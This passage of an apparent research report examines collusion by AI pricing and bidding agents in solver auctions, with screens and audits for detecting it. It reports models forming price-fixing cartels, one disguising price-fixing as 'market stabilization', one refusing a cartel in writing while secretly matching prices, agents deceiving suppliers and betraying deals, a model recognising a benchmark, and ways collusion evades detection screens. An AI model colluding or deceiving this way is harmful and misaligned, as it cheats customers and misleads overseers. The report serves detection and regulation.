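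Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a different business simulation that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These samples are too small to rank the two models reliably, because a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if both were equally prone to collude.

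Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. That accounts for part of the difference, but the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was still more than twice as high. In one run, it first ruled out price-fixing in its reasoning as unethical and illegal, then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, a plan that its emails alone would not have revealed.

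Price agreements between agents can be fragile. In a July game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, summarising a TechCrunch article). If every customer chooses the cheapest machine, the agent that undercuts the others earns 64 cents on every bottle sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them.

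The simple theory doesn't predict this mixture of deals and betrayals. The agents knew that the simulation would last a year. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so everyone should cheat then. That removes the reason to cooperate on the day before, and so on back to the start. Perfectly calculating agents would therefore never have formed a cartel, while very patient agents in an endless game would have had no reason to break one after a day. These agents formed a cartel and then broke it, so the formulas help explain their incentives but don't predict their behaviour.

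The next generation of models behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports four Arena games between the three models.

| Model | Arena games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Started every cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | Accepted invitations |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | Never accepted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
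| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | Considered and rejected it about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

The large change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may partly reflect their different opponents, since a cartel needs at least two willing members. Four games is also a very small sample, and a model that colluded in half of its games would still have a 6 per cent chance of playing four without colluding. All three models deceived suppliers, so none of them became honest in general. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel, so collusion isn't necessary for doing well in this test.

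Recognising a test may also affect how a model behaves. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which had recognised that it was in the benchmark and recalled details of the paper describing it. A model that recognises a test might collude because nobody would be hurt, or avoid colluding because it is being watched, and Opus 4.8's reasoning included both ideas.

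### Do these results apply to solvers?

Researchers told the agents in these experiments to maximise profit, so that instruction may have caused the collusion. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, the eight models with downloadable weights behaved no differently. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted the channel every time. The objection matters less for solvers, because their owners run them for profit and would give them much the same instruction.

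A bigger difference is that agents in the Arena could message one another freely. Solver auctions don't provide a way for rivals to do this, and no firm has to let its bidding software read a competitor's messages. This probably rules out most of what happened in the Arena, where agents made their deals by email. It doesn't rule out the collusion that Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues found, since their agents only saw past prices. Solvers can likewise see from the ledger who filled each order and at what price. Since CoW began hiding bids until the deadline, its solvers can't react to one another during an auction, but they can still react in the next one.

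None of the simulations had courts, fines or customers who could sue. Opus 4.8 once turned down a deal because it was risky and probably against the rules, and in another run it first considered whether anyone would report such a deal. Real penalties might deter some agents if they expected someone to notice. But Fable 5 pursued price-fixing after calling it illegal, which suggests that knowing the law isn't always enough to deter an agent. A human trader at a solver firm could go to prison for fixing prices, but an agent has nothing of its own to lose, so penalties have to deter the people who deploy it.

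Most of the experimental markets also had only two or three sellers, and collusion usually gets harder as the number grows. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 56 per cent with four. But such small numbers are fairly realistic for many solver venues. UniswapX was recently about as concentrated as a market with two equal firms, and CoW as one with four.

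More basically, a vending machine's price is public and stays up all day, while a solver bids once on each order, often in secret, and its costs change from one order to the next. A rival that bids low may be colluding, or it may have no good route. This makes it harder for agents to learn from bids alone that the others are holding back, or to punish the right one. If several agent-solvers use the same model, however, each may find it easier to predict the others' bids.

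### The record on real solvers

None of this shows whether the firms that fill orders today collude. The studies of solvers' market shares didn't test for collusion, and the lack of recent votes to slash a solver on CoW is weak evidence against it, since colluding solvers could pass every automatic check.

Some indirect evidence suggests that searchers compete. Searchers who ran sandwich attacks on Ethereum paid 95 per cent of the value to block producers, according to Adadurov and colleagues. A ring that held down bids across that market would have kept much more. For arbitrage between pools, the share was only 67 per cent. Collusion could explain the lower share, but unequal ability among searchers would explain it just as well.

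Prices also limit how much a ring could have taken on the largest orders. The fund behind the Ethereum Name Service lost only about $13 on a $250,000 order, measured against the public mid-price. Even if every solver had agreed to bid less on these orders, they could have taken little more than that unless honest solvers would have beaten the mid-price.

A merger can have the same effect on bidding as a bidding ring, without any secret agreement. When Barter bought Copium's code in 2025, two sets of bids could become one, and nobody had to trust a rival not to bid. For thinly traded tokens, where users have no good public price to compare with, it is still unclear whether bidders collude.

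## Finding collusion in the record of bids

Bidders who collude usually leave traces in their bids. Economists call statistical tests for these traces "screens", and competition authorities have long used them on public contracts. Solver auctions suit these tests well because the auctions happen thousands of times a day and at least one venue publishes the losing bids.

### What CoW publishes

docs.rs' *SolverCompetition*, a page of software documentation, explains that CoW Protocol's public record of an auction contains every solution that solvers submitted. According to docs.rs' *cow-orderbook 0.2.0*, each entry gives the solver's address, its score and rank, the prices it proposed, whether it won, and whether the fairness filter rejected it. There is also a field for the reference score, which is what the auction would have reached without that solver.

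The record doesn't show what each solver could have delivered, and it has no entry for a solver that stays out of an auction. Scores also reflect more than price, since CoW Protocol expects solvers to lower them to cover transaction costs and the risk of failing to settle. A low bid could therefore reflect a poor route, a cautious allowance for risk, or a deal with a rival.

Other venues reveal less. Zhang could match UniswapX trades to solvers and compare their prices with an outside reference, but the ledger shows only the trades that went through, and the losing quotes go privately to Uniswap Labs. On 1inch Fusion, Zhang couldn't reliably identify which resolver had filled an order.

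### The classical screens

| Suspicious pattern | Data needed | Public for CoW? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices stay worse than a competitive benchmark | Winning bids, outside prices | Yes | High costs or fast-moving markets |
| Bids are unusually close together, or none is close to the winner's | All bids | Yes | Solvers use the same pools, or one has a better route |
| Firms take turns winning, or one keeps losing to another | Names of bidders and winners | Yes | Firms differ in costs and specialities |
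| Bids move together after removing the effect of public information | All bids, and the information behind them | Partly | A common owner or data source |

The first screen is only as reliable as its benchmark. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) studies a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. While the cartel operated, the lowest bids matched or exceeded the engineers' cost estimates, because the engineers had come to base their estimates on cartel prices. After the cartel collapsed in March 2005, the lowest bids fell to about 30 percentage points below the estimates. Prices in public pools are a safer benchmark for solvers because a ring doesn't set them. However, a ring can still bid just above those prices, as in section 5.

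The second screen measures how spread out the bids are. According to *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), it can work because cartel members know each other's bids and coordinate them, which changes the distribution. Whether the spread grows or shrinks depends on the auction's rules. In the previous section's example, solver A could deliver a surplus of $10, B $8 and C $5. The table shows plausible bids if A and B collude and B submits a cover bid, one it intends to lose. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

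| Auction | Conduct | A | B | C | Coefficient of variation | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Honest | $7.50 | $6.50 | $4.50 | 0.25 | $1.00 |
| Sealed first-price | A and B collude | $4.60 | $4.40 | $4.50 | 0.02 | $0.10 |
| CoW's reward rule | Honest | $10.00 | $8.00 | $5.00 | 0.33 | $2.00 |
| CoW's reward rule | A and B collude | $10.00 | $4.90 | $5.00 | 0.44 | $5.00 |

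In a first-price auction, the ring makes the bids more similar, because A offers only slightly more than C. Under CoW's rule, A bids its full $10 to collect the largest reward, so the ring widens the gap between bids. An investigator looking for unusually similar bids on CoW would miss the ring. The difference between the winner's score and its reference score is more informative, though it also grows if A finds a better route.

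Another reason close bids are weak evidence of collusion on CoW is that most of its trades go through public pools, so honest solvers often find nearly the same route and bid nearly the same amount.

*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) applied twelve screens of this kind to repeated electricity auctions, and most differed significantly between collusive and non-collusive periods. The number of bids was the exception, probably because the rules required power plants to take part. Bidder counts could be similarly uninformative on CoW, where the weekly pool pays solvers for serious losing bids.

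Most cartels don't include every bidder, so investigators also test small groups. A screen on groups of three can detect larger cartels, while one on groups of four can't isolate a cartel of three. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. CoW's 22 or so active solvers form 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three. If a screen wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest groups, it would flag about 77 groups of three in a market with no collusion.

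### Who keeps losing to whom?

Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, developed a screen that needs only the names of the bidders and the winner in each auction. For each pair of firms that met at least three times, they calculate how often one would be expected to beat the other if every bidder in an auction had the same chance of winning. They report the pair if one firm beat the other at least three times and more often than chance could plausibly explain, after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

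They applied this to 200,065 Philippine public works contracts from 2017 to 2025 and found 8,728 such relationships. Two of the three district offices that investigators had referred for bid rigging were among the twelve with the highest share of affected contracts in 2023–2025. There are about 190 offices, so a random ranking would do this well only about 1 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only three offices.

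The same screen would do badly on solvers A, B and C. If all three bid honestly in ten auctions, A wins every time. If each solver were equally likely to win, that would happen once in 59,049 tries, so the screen would report B and C as suspicious losers. Suppose instead that A and B collude by taking turns staying out over twenty auctions. They never bid against each other, so the screen can't connect them. C loses ten times to each, and equal chances would produce each run of losses once in 1,024 tries, so the screen would report C, the only solver outside the ring, as a suspected helper of both.

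Villamil and Kertész designed their screen to detect cover bids, so it misses rings whose members stay out of the bidding. The false alarm under honest bidding is a more basic problem. They acknowledge that lasting cost advantages can produce the same pattern as collusion, and they recommend using the screen to decide where to investigate.

### A cartel that bid like competitors

The fourth screen tries to remove cost differences. An investigator predicts each bid from public information, such as a builder's distance from the site or, for a solver, the order's size and current pool prices. The residual is the part of the bid that the prediction doesn't explain. If firms bid independently, one firm's residuals shouldn't help predict another's. A related test checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way, as competitors with similar businesses should.

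The Ticino cartel shows how this can fail. From 1999 to 2005, nearly all of the canton's road builders met weekly to share out contracts under a written agreement of thirteen articles. They favoured firms near the site with little other work, and these firms usually had the lowest costs. The others prepared cover bids that they could justify from the tender documents. The firms made no side payments, and any firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt.

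The market looked competitive because the cheapest firm usually won and the bids followed costs. Imhof and colleagues found that the standard tests produced many false negatives, even though they estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45 per cent. The study had unusually good evidence of what the firms had agreed because its lead author, David Imhof, works for the Swiss Competition Commission, which investigated the case.

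A ring of solvers could have the same effect if the solver with the best route always won at a reduced bid. The benchmark screen would then be more useful than the tests of how bids relate to costs, but only if the benchmark was close to the competitive price.

### Regret audits

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller separately. It assumes that a competitive seller does the best it can given what its rivals are doing, so the auditor checks whether the seller would have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others.

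Let p_t be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and x_t(p) the amount it would have sold at price p. A replacement rule σ changes every use of one price to another, for instance every 0.66 to 0.60. The seller's calibrated regret is

the largest value, over all rules σ, of the average of [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)].

A seller fails the audit if the extra amount it could have earned per round by charging a different price doesn't shrink towards zero as it gains experience. A seller that keeps its price high only because it fears a price war would fail, since a lower price would have earned more in each round taken separately.

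In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Now suppose the sellers collude, and both charge 0.66. Seller 1 can also recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30. Its average profit per buyer works out as follows:

| Seller 1's prices | Profit per buyer |
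|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

Calibrated regret shows that the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66. A simpler audit that compares the seller only with the best single price would find nothing wrong.

The audit allows sellers' prices to move together when there is a good reason. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because demand is higher, and each is still doing the best it can for itself.

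For solvers, the audit would use bids. In the first-price ring above, B can deliver $8 but bids $4.40 and loses to A's $4.60. B's regret is large, because it would have won and kept $3.30 if it had bid $4.70 each time. A's regret is only about 10 cents, because $4.60 was close to the lowest bid that could win. The audit would flag B and pass A, even though A makes most of the profit before any side payment.

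Honest bidders also have some regret. In the honest first-price auction, B bid $6.50, but a bid of $7.60 would have won and left it a 40-cent profit. An auditor therefore has to set the regret threshold above zero. High regret also doesn't prove collusion, as Hartline and colleagues accept. For example, the language models in section 6 that bid too low in second-price auctions would have had high regret because they misunderstood the rules.

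An auditor doesn't know how much an ordinary shop would have sold at prices it never tried, so the original audit required sellers to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices. The auditor's task is easier on CoW, because the losing bids in an auction for a single order show exactly what bid would have won.

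Costs are harder to establish. If B claimed it could deliver only $4.50, bidding $4.70 would have lost money and its regret would disappear. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that learning programs that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a good estimate of their costs, but could pass when the auditor accepted a wide range of possible costs. Public pools limit how much a solver can overstate its costs. If a pool route would have delivered $7 after transaction costs, B can't plausibly claim that $4.50 was its best. But B could still hide any advantage it had over the pools.

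### When every bidder's own record looks competitive

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss to the seller that no test of a single bidder's record can detect. Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the higher bid averages 2/3. If the two bids are always identical, the seller receives an average of only 1/2, the same as from one bidder alone.

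| How the two bids relate | Average bid, each bidder | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always identical | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One is high when the other is low | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The seller gets a quarter less when the bids are identical than when they are independent, even though each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases. This is because a second bidder raises the seller's revenue only by bidding more than the first, which never happens when the bids are identical.

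A test that looks at one bidder at a time therefore does no better than chance. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it also flags 5 per cent of colluding ones, however many auctions it covers. In simulations with 20,000 auctions, a combination of six such tests flagged only 2 per cent, while a test that compared pairs of bidders always found the connection. Each bidder's record is still worth checking on its own, because a common influence that lasts over several auctions shows up there.

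Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits would miss this as well, for a different reason. Their honest bidders have positive regret because their bids include some unexplained variation. In one simulation with values between 0 and 1, honest regret was 0.0084, and making the variation nearly identical across bidders lowered it by 0.0068. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass bidders with nearly identical variation. Xu and colleagues verified this in several simulated markets but haven't proved it in general. The argument also depends on the variation being noise. If the variation came from private information about costs, honest bidders might have little regret, and an auditor could use a stricter threshold.

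Independent competitors weaken the effect. The seller's average revenue fell by 0.015 when two bidders' variation was strongly related and nobody else took part, but by only 0.003 when two independent competitors also took part.

The arrangement also isn't stable among bidders who understand it. Xu and colleagues show that a bidder who could see the common influence would gain by responding to it, and that if everyone keeps responding, the market returns to competition and the extra profit disappears. The arrangement is more likely to last if the bidders don't know about it, for example because two firms happen to use the same AI model. The user would still lose money, although this would be neither a bidding ring nor tacit collusion, since neither firm is holding back or expecting punishment.

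### Do agents built on the same model bid alike?

To test this, Xu and colleagues had twenty language models from nineteen developers bid for artificial orders in a first-price auction. They gave each model three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it, which made sixty agents. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output.)

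They then removed everything they could predict from the six facts the agents saw about each order, including its size, its urgency and the number of competitors, and measured the correlation between the residuals. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was +0.053 between two agents built on the same model and +0.0001 between agents built on different models.

| Temperature | Same model | 95% confidence interval | Different models |
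|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The correlation falls as temperature rises, a trend that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002 in a test that accounts for differences between developers). But only the correlation at temperature 0.3 is clearly different from zero, and at 1.0, a common default, there is no sign of one. The effect also varied widely between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05.

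When the researchers used only two of the six facts to predict the bids, the same-model correlation at 0.3 was +0.110, about twice as high as with all six. An auditor who overlooks some of the information that agents share will overestimate how closely they are linked.

A correlation of 0.053 costs the user very little. If two solvers' bids follow bell curves with the same average μ, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, then

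average highest bid = μ + σ × √((1 − ρ) ÷ π).

The table uses a standard deviation of $10.

| Correlation | What the second bidder adds | User's loss compared with independent bids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.64 | |
| 0.053 | $5.49 | $0.15 |
| 0.50 | $3.99 | $1.65 |
| 0.81 | $2.46 | $3.18 |
| 1 | $0 | $5.64 |

Different models' outputs may be more strongly correlated in other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts are more alike than bids because all competent models approach the same truth, while there is no single correct bid. Agent-solvers that set their bids by forecasting price movements could therefore bid somewhat alike, even if they used different models. The bidding experiment didn't test this, and it used mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini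 and Claude 3 Haiku.

Raising the temperature might reduce the correlation between agents, but it also makes each agent's bids more erratic. In the experiment, the spread of bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest. A solver that bids erratically will sometimes lose orders it could have filled well, so a rule requiring high temperatures could harm users more than a correlation this small would.

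### Correlated bids among Ethereum's block builders

A pairwise test can find correlated bids, but interpreting the result requires knowing how correlated honest bids normally are. Xu and colleagues measured this in Ethereum's block-building auctions, using 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. Public information left about 45 per cent of the variation between bids unexplained.

Five per cent of builder pairs had a residual correlation above 0.9, whereas almost every pair's would be close to zero if builders bid independently. Some of these pairs were a single operator using several identities, which is legal. After the researchers removed the pairs they could identify this way, 5 per cent of the rest still had a correlation above 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same times, which may share equipment, 5 per cent of the remaining pairs had a correlation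 above 0.50.

A screen that wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of such pairs therefore has to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. By the formula above, two bidders just below the threshold could cost a seller a third to half of what a second bidder normally adds, or somewhat more if the threshold is at the upper end of that range. The losses are smaller when competitors are present. The researchers estimate that two coordinated builders could take about 0.5 per cent of validators' revenue without exceeding a threshold of 0.50, and that five could take 4.6 per cent.

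More data makes the estimate of each correlation more precise but doesn't show what caused it. The researchers took 55 pairs of bidders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and compared the correlations across 100 of those auctions with the correlations across 3,000. In randomly shuffled data, the correlation that 5 per cent of pairs exceeded fell from 0.153 to 0.028, as it should when chance matters less. In the real data, it fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

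Better information might help an auditor. Builders react to prices on outside exchanges and to private orders, and accounting for more of these influences should leave less correlation unexplained. The researchers tried to remove common movements statistically, without identifying their causes, but this made the test less powerful.

The remaining pairs may not have been honest either. The researchers describe them as lawful or unattributed, meaning that nobody has shown they colluded. If some of them did, the true threshold for honest builders would be lower, and the screen would miss some of the collusion it was meant to catch.

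### Counting operators

Five pairs of builder identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other. The same operator ran both identities in each pair. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, although nothing about them is illegal. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent operators in a market instead of trying to distinguish conspiracies from shared ownership by looking at bids.

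They did this for one day of Ethereum auctions, using two sets of labels that link identities to operators. The Herfindahl index here is based on how often each builder held the highest bid, which isn't quite the same as market share.

| Counting method | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Identities grouped by operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
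| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that appears to have the equivalent of fifteen equal firms has between four and five once the labels are applied.

However, the labels cover only 24 of the 48 builders active that day, and a builder that has never won a block can't get a label. Similar bidding can fill some of the gaps. A random pair of builders with the same operator had more closely correlated bids than a random other pair about 95 per cent of the time. But the known same-operator pairs came from only six operators, so the true figure could be between 75 and 99 per cent. Grouping builders by bids alone also made serious mistakes. With one setting, it merged two separately labelled operators that together held 17.5 per cent of the highest bids, and split up another operator's five identities.

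A bigger limitation is that the study's experiment tested language models, while the block builders in its Ethereum data don't run them, as Xu and colleagues point out. The experiment shows that bids from agents built on one model can be slightly correlated, and the Ethereum data show that much stronger correlations are common in a real auction for other reasons. Neither shows that agent-solvers would cost users much.

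Counting operators should be easier for CoW than for Ethereum, because CoW vets its solvers and presumably knows which firms run them, but its public record contains only addresses. If CoW published the owner of each address, anyone could recalculate the concentration figures in section 4 by owner instead of by solver name. CoW could also ask solvers which AI models they use, though sharing a model wouldn't justify counting two firms as one unless their bids were far more alike than the 0.053 in the experiment.

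But an accurate count wouldn't expose a ring of separate firms, because A, B and C would still count as three independent operators after agreeing to hold down their bids. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) finds that market data may reveal an anomaly without showing which agent caused it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) concludes that outcomes alone aren't enough to establish or rule out collusion. With AI agents, an investigator may be able to run the bidder itself and see how it responds when a rival suddenly bids more.

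## Finding collusion by testing the agents

A record of bids shows what solvers did, but collusion depends on what they would have done if one of them had cheated. If the threat of punishment works, nobody cheats, so the punishment never appears in the record. An investigator can't rerun a market of human traders with one of them cheating, but anyone with access to AI agents can copy them, force one copy to cheat and see how the others respond.

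### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* applies this idea to the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 each. Competing firms would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. The audit works like this:

1. Let the agents play for a while, then copy the whole market, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices.
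2. In the copy, cut one agent's price by 10 per cent for one period.
3. Run both versions for several more periods and compare the rival's prices. The versions share their random numbers, so any difference should come from the cut.
4. Compare the rival's response with that of a firm that only maximises its current profit.
5. Compare the cheater's profits in the two versions to see whether the cut paid.

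Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and the cheater cuts its price to $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. Part of that response could be ordinary competition, since a firm's most profitable price usually falls when a competitor cuts its price. At these prices, a firm maximizing only its current profit would drop to $1.73, lowering its price by about 43 cents for each dollar of the cut.

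The table shows the cheater's gain or loss as a percentage of one period's profit under competition, assuming the cheater returns to $1.81 after one period and the rival after two.

| Rival's next price | Period of the cut | Next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.81 (ignores the cut) | +18% | 0% | +18% |
| $1.73 (maximises current profit) | +18% | −18% | 0% |
| $1.63 (matches the cut) | +18% | −42% | −24% |

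The cut is unprofitable even when the rival doesn't punish it, so an unprofitable cut is weak evidence of punishment. The size of the rival's response is more informative.

To check that the audit works, Tran and Yu told some agents to punish price cuts, and the audit detected them. They also tested agents told to care only about the current period. Finally, they multiplied all costs and prices by ten. A strategy based on the market should then produce prices ten times as high, while a fixed habit may not.

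Without a forced cut, two copies of a model should behave identically, but this is hard to achieve when the model runs on someone else's servers. The copies made the same choice 94 to 98 per cent of the time when the researchers ran the model themselves, but only 23 to 45 per cent of the time through OpenAI's service. These mismatches make the results noisier but don't bias them.

### Which agents punish

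| Agents | Typical price | Rival's response per $1 of cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | $1.80 | $1.30 | No |
| Language model trained against copies of itself | $1.50 | $0.00 | No |
| Same model, trained against a rival that copies its last price | $2.00 | $0.00 | Yes |
| Same model, trained against a cheating rival (first run) | $2.00 | $1.00 | No |
| Phi-4, with a prompt but no training | $1.86 | $0.06 | Yes |

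A firm that maximised only current profit would respond with about 30 to 45 cents. The Q-learners clearly exceed this, as Calvano and colleagues' results suggested.

The three trained agents in the table all started as Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to repeat choices that had led to higher profits. Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge 50 cents above cost and ignore its rival. It had learned a fixed markup rather than a strategy, since it still added 50 cents when all costs were ten times as high and the competitive markup was $4.73.

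The model learned that price cuts were unprofitable by playing against a rival that copied its last price. When it was then paired with a copy of itself, both charged $2.00 because each had learned to expect that the other would match a cut. But neither copy responded to cuts, so either could have made more money by undercutting the other.

Another rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it in about half of all periods, unless a price war deterred it. The model learned to match these cuts. When Tran and Yu paired copies of this agent, the results varied across nine training runs:

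- In four runs, the copies kept prices high and a 10 per cent cut lost money.
- In three runs, they kept prices high but the cut paid.
- In two runs, prices collapsed to cost or below.

With only nine runs, the true share in which agents enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. The enforcement was also weak, because price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable and only larger ones reliably lost money.

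Even so, the result is worrying because nobody trained these agents to collude. They learned to respond to a competitor that kept undercutting them, and the same response supported high prices when they competed against copies of themselves. This could happen if several firms bought the same pricing agent.

These agents never learned to start a price war, because they almost never tried one. Each run included 5 to 23 price wars in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to start them in all four runs, though in three it did so mostly in situations like those it had trained in. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered price wars on their own in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience. Agents that explore more widely during training could therefore learn harsher punishments.

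Of nine language models given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched 10 per cent cuts in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other cartel-like outcomes came from pricing rules that ignored the market. For example, Phi-4's prices were close to the monopoly level when the product cost $1, but slightly below the competitive level when it cost $10. Someone who tested only the $1 version might have concluded that Phi-4 was colluding.

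### Is the punishment really a deterrent?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question what a forced price cut proves, even for Q-learners. They trained 1,024 pairs, stopped the learning and forced one agent in each pair to cut its price for one period. The cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But they also calculated the most profitable way to cheat against each partner, allowing for later responses, and found that it raised the cheater's profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

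The agents also cut their own prices in response to a forced price increase, which would be an unusual way to enforce a cartel. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the measure of collusion fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices therefore depended on a routine that each pair had developed together and couldn't use with other agents.

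Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than ordinary competition and makes the tested price cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask whether any form of cheating would be profitable. Their stricter test matters more if an agent's owner might look for a better way to cheat. An audit should therefore include price increases and longer cuts as well as a single brief cut.

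### Why the same price may need a different remedy

Two of the trained agents charged $2.00 when each was paired with a copy of itself, but one pair ignored price cuts and the other matched them.

If the agents ignore price cuts, either firm can undercut the other without retaliation and earn an extra 39 per cent of a period's competitive profit. A new competitor could do the same. The firms could also fix the problem accidentally by changing the prompt, the training or the model. If the agents match price cuts, a firm that lowers its price alone can lose money, and a new competitor may face the same response. The remedy then has to make price cuts harder to notice or change how the agents respond.

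The audit can also show which agent needs to change. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both still charged $2.00. The agent that ignored its rival lost money when it cut its price, because the other agent matched the cut. The matching agent made more money when it cut its own price.

The distinction between a cartel and a habit is less clear for AI agents than for people. Tran and Yu restored one of GPT-5.2's cartel-like sessions, including its written plan to match price cuts, and changed one sentence of its instructions so that only current profit counted. The agent then stopped punishing price cuts. It lowered its price by only 40 cents for each dollar its rival cut, about as much as would be expected under ordinary competition.

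### Adapting the test to solvers

In the first-price ring from the previous section, solver A bids $4.60, B bids $4.40 and C bids $4.50. An auditor could copy this market and make B bid $4.70, which would win the order.

If A expected B to bid $4.70 again, A's most profitable response would be to bid slightly more, perhaps $4.80. A bid just above $8 would beat anything B could offer, but would cost A about $3.20 more per order. If A started bidding just above $8 on every order, that would look much more like punishment.

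The test could miss punishment that takes place outside the auction. Suppose A pays B to hold back and stops paying when B cheats. Unless the copied market includes those payments, the auditor won't see the punishment.

Under CoW's reward rule, the ring hardly needs to punish B's bids. A already bids its full $10, so B can't win by raising its bid to $8. The auditor would find that B's higher bid earned little and drew no response, even though the two were colluding. The auditor would learn more by asking why B had been bidding only $4.90 when it could deliver $8.

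### Attempted and effective collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which agents are supposed to work together but some form a coalition with its own goal. The simulated tasks include moving patients between hospitals, assigning software work and scheduling meetings.

For each task, they compare the group's result with the best it could have achieved, or with what the same agents achieve without collusion. The difference is the group's regret. To see who benefits, they also calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is

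average regret of the other agents − average regret of coalition members.

If members could each have gained 1 point and the others 4, for example, the coalition's advantage is 3 points. A separate language model reads the agents' messages and scores them for signs of collusion. Together, the two measures distinguish three cases:

| | Messages suggest collusion | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
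| Coalition gains an advantage | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
| Coalition gains no advantage | Attempted collusion | No sign of collusion |

In the solver example, if A and B agree to hold back but B bids $8 anyway, the seller loses nothing and the collusion is only attempted. If B keeps its promise and the seller's surplus falls from $8 to $5, the collusion is effective. A venue may want to act in both cases, but only the second requires compensation.

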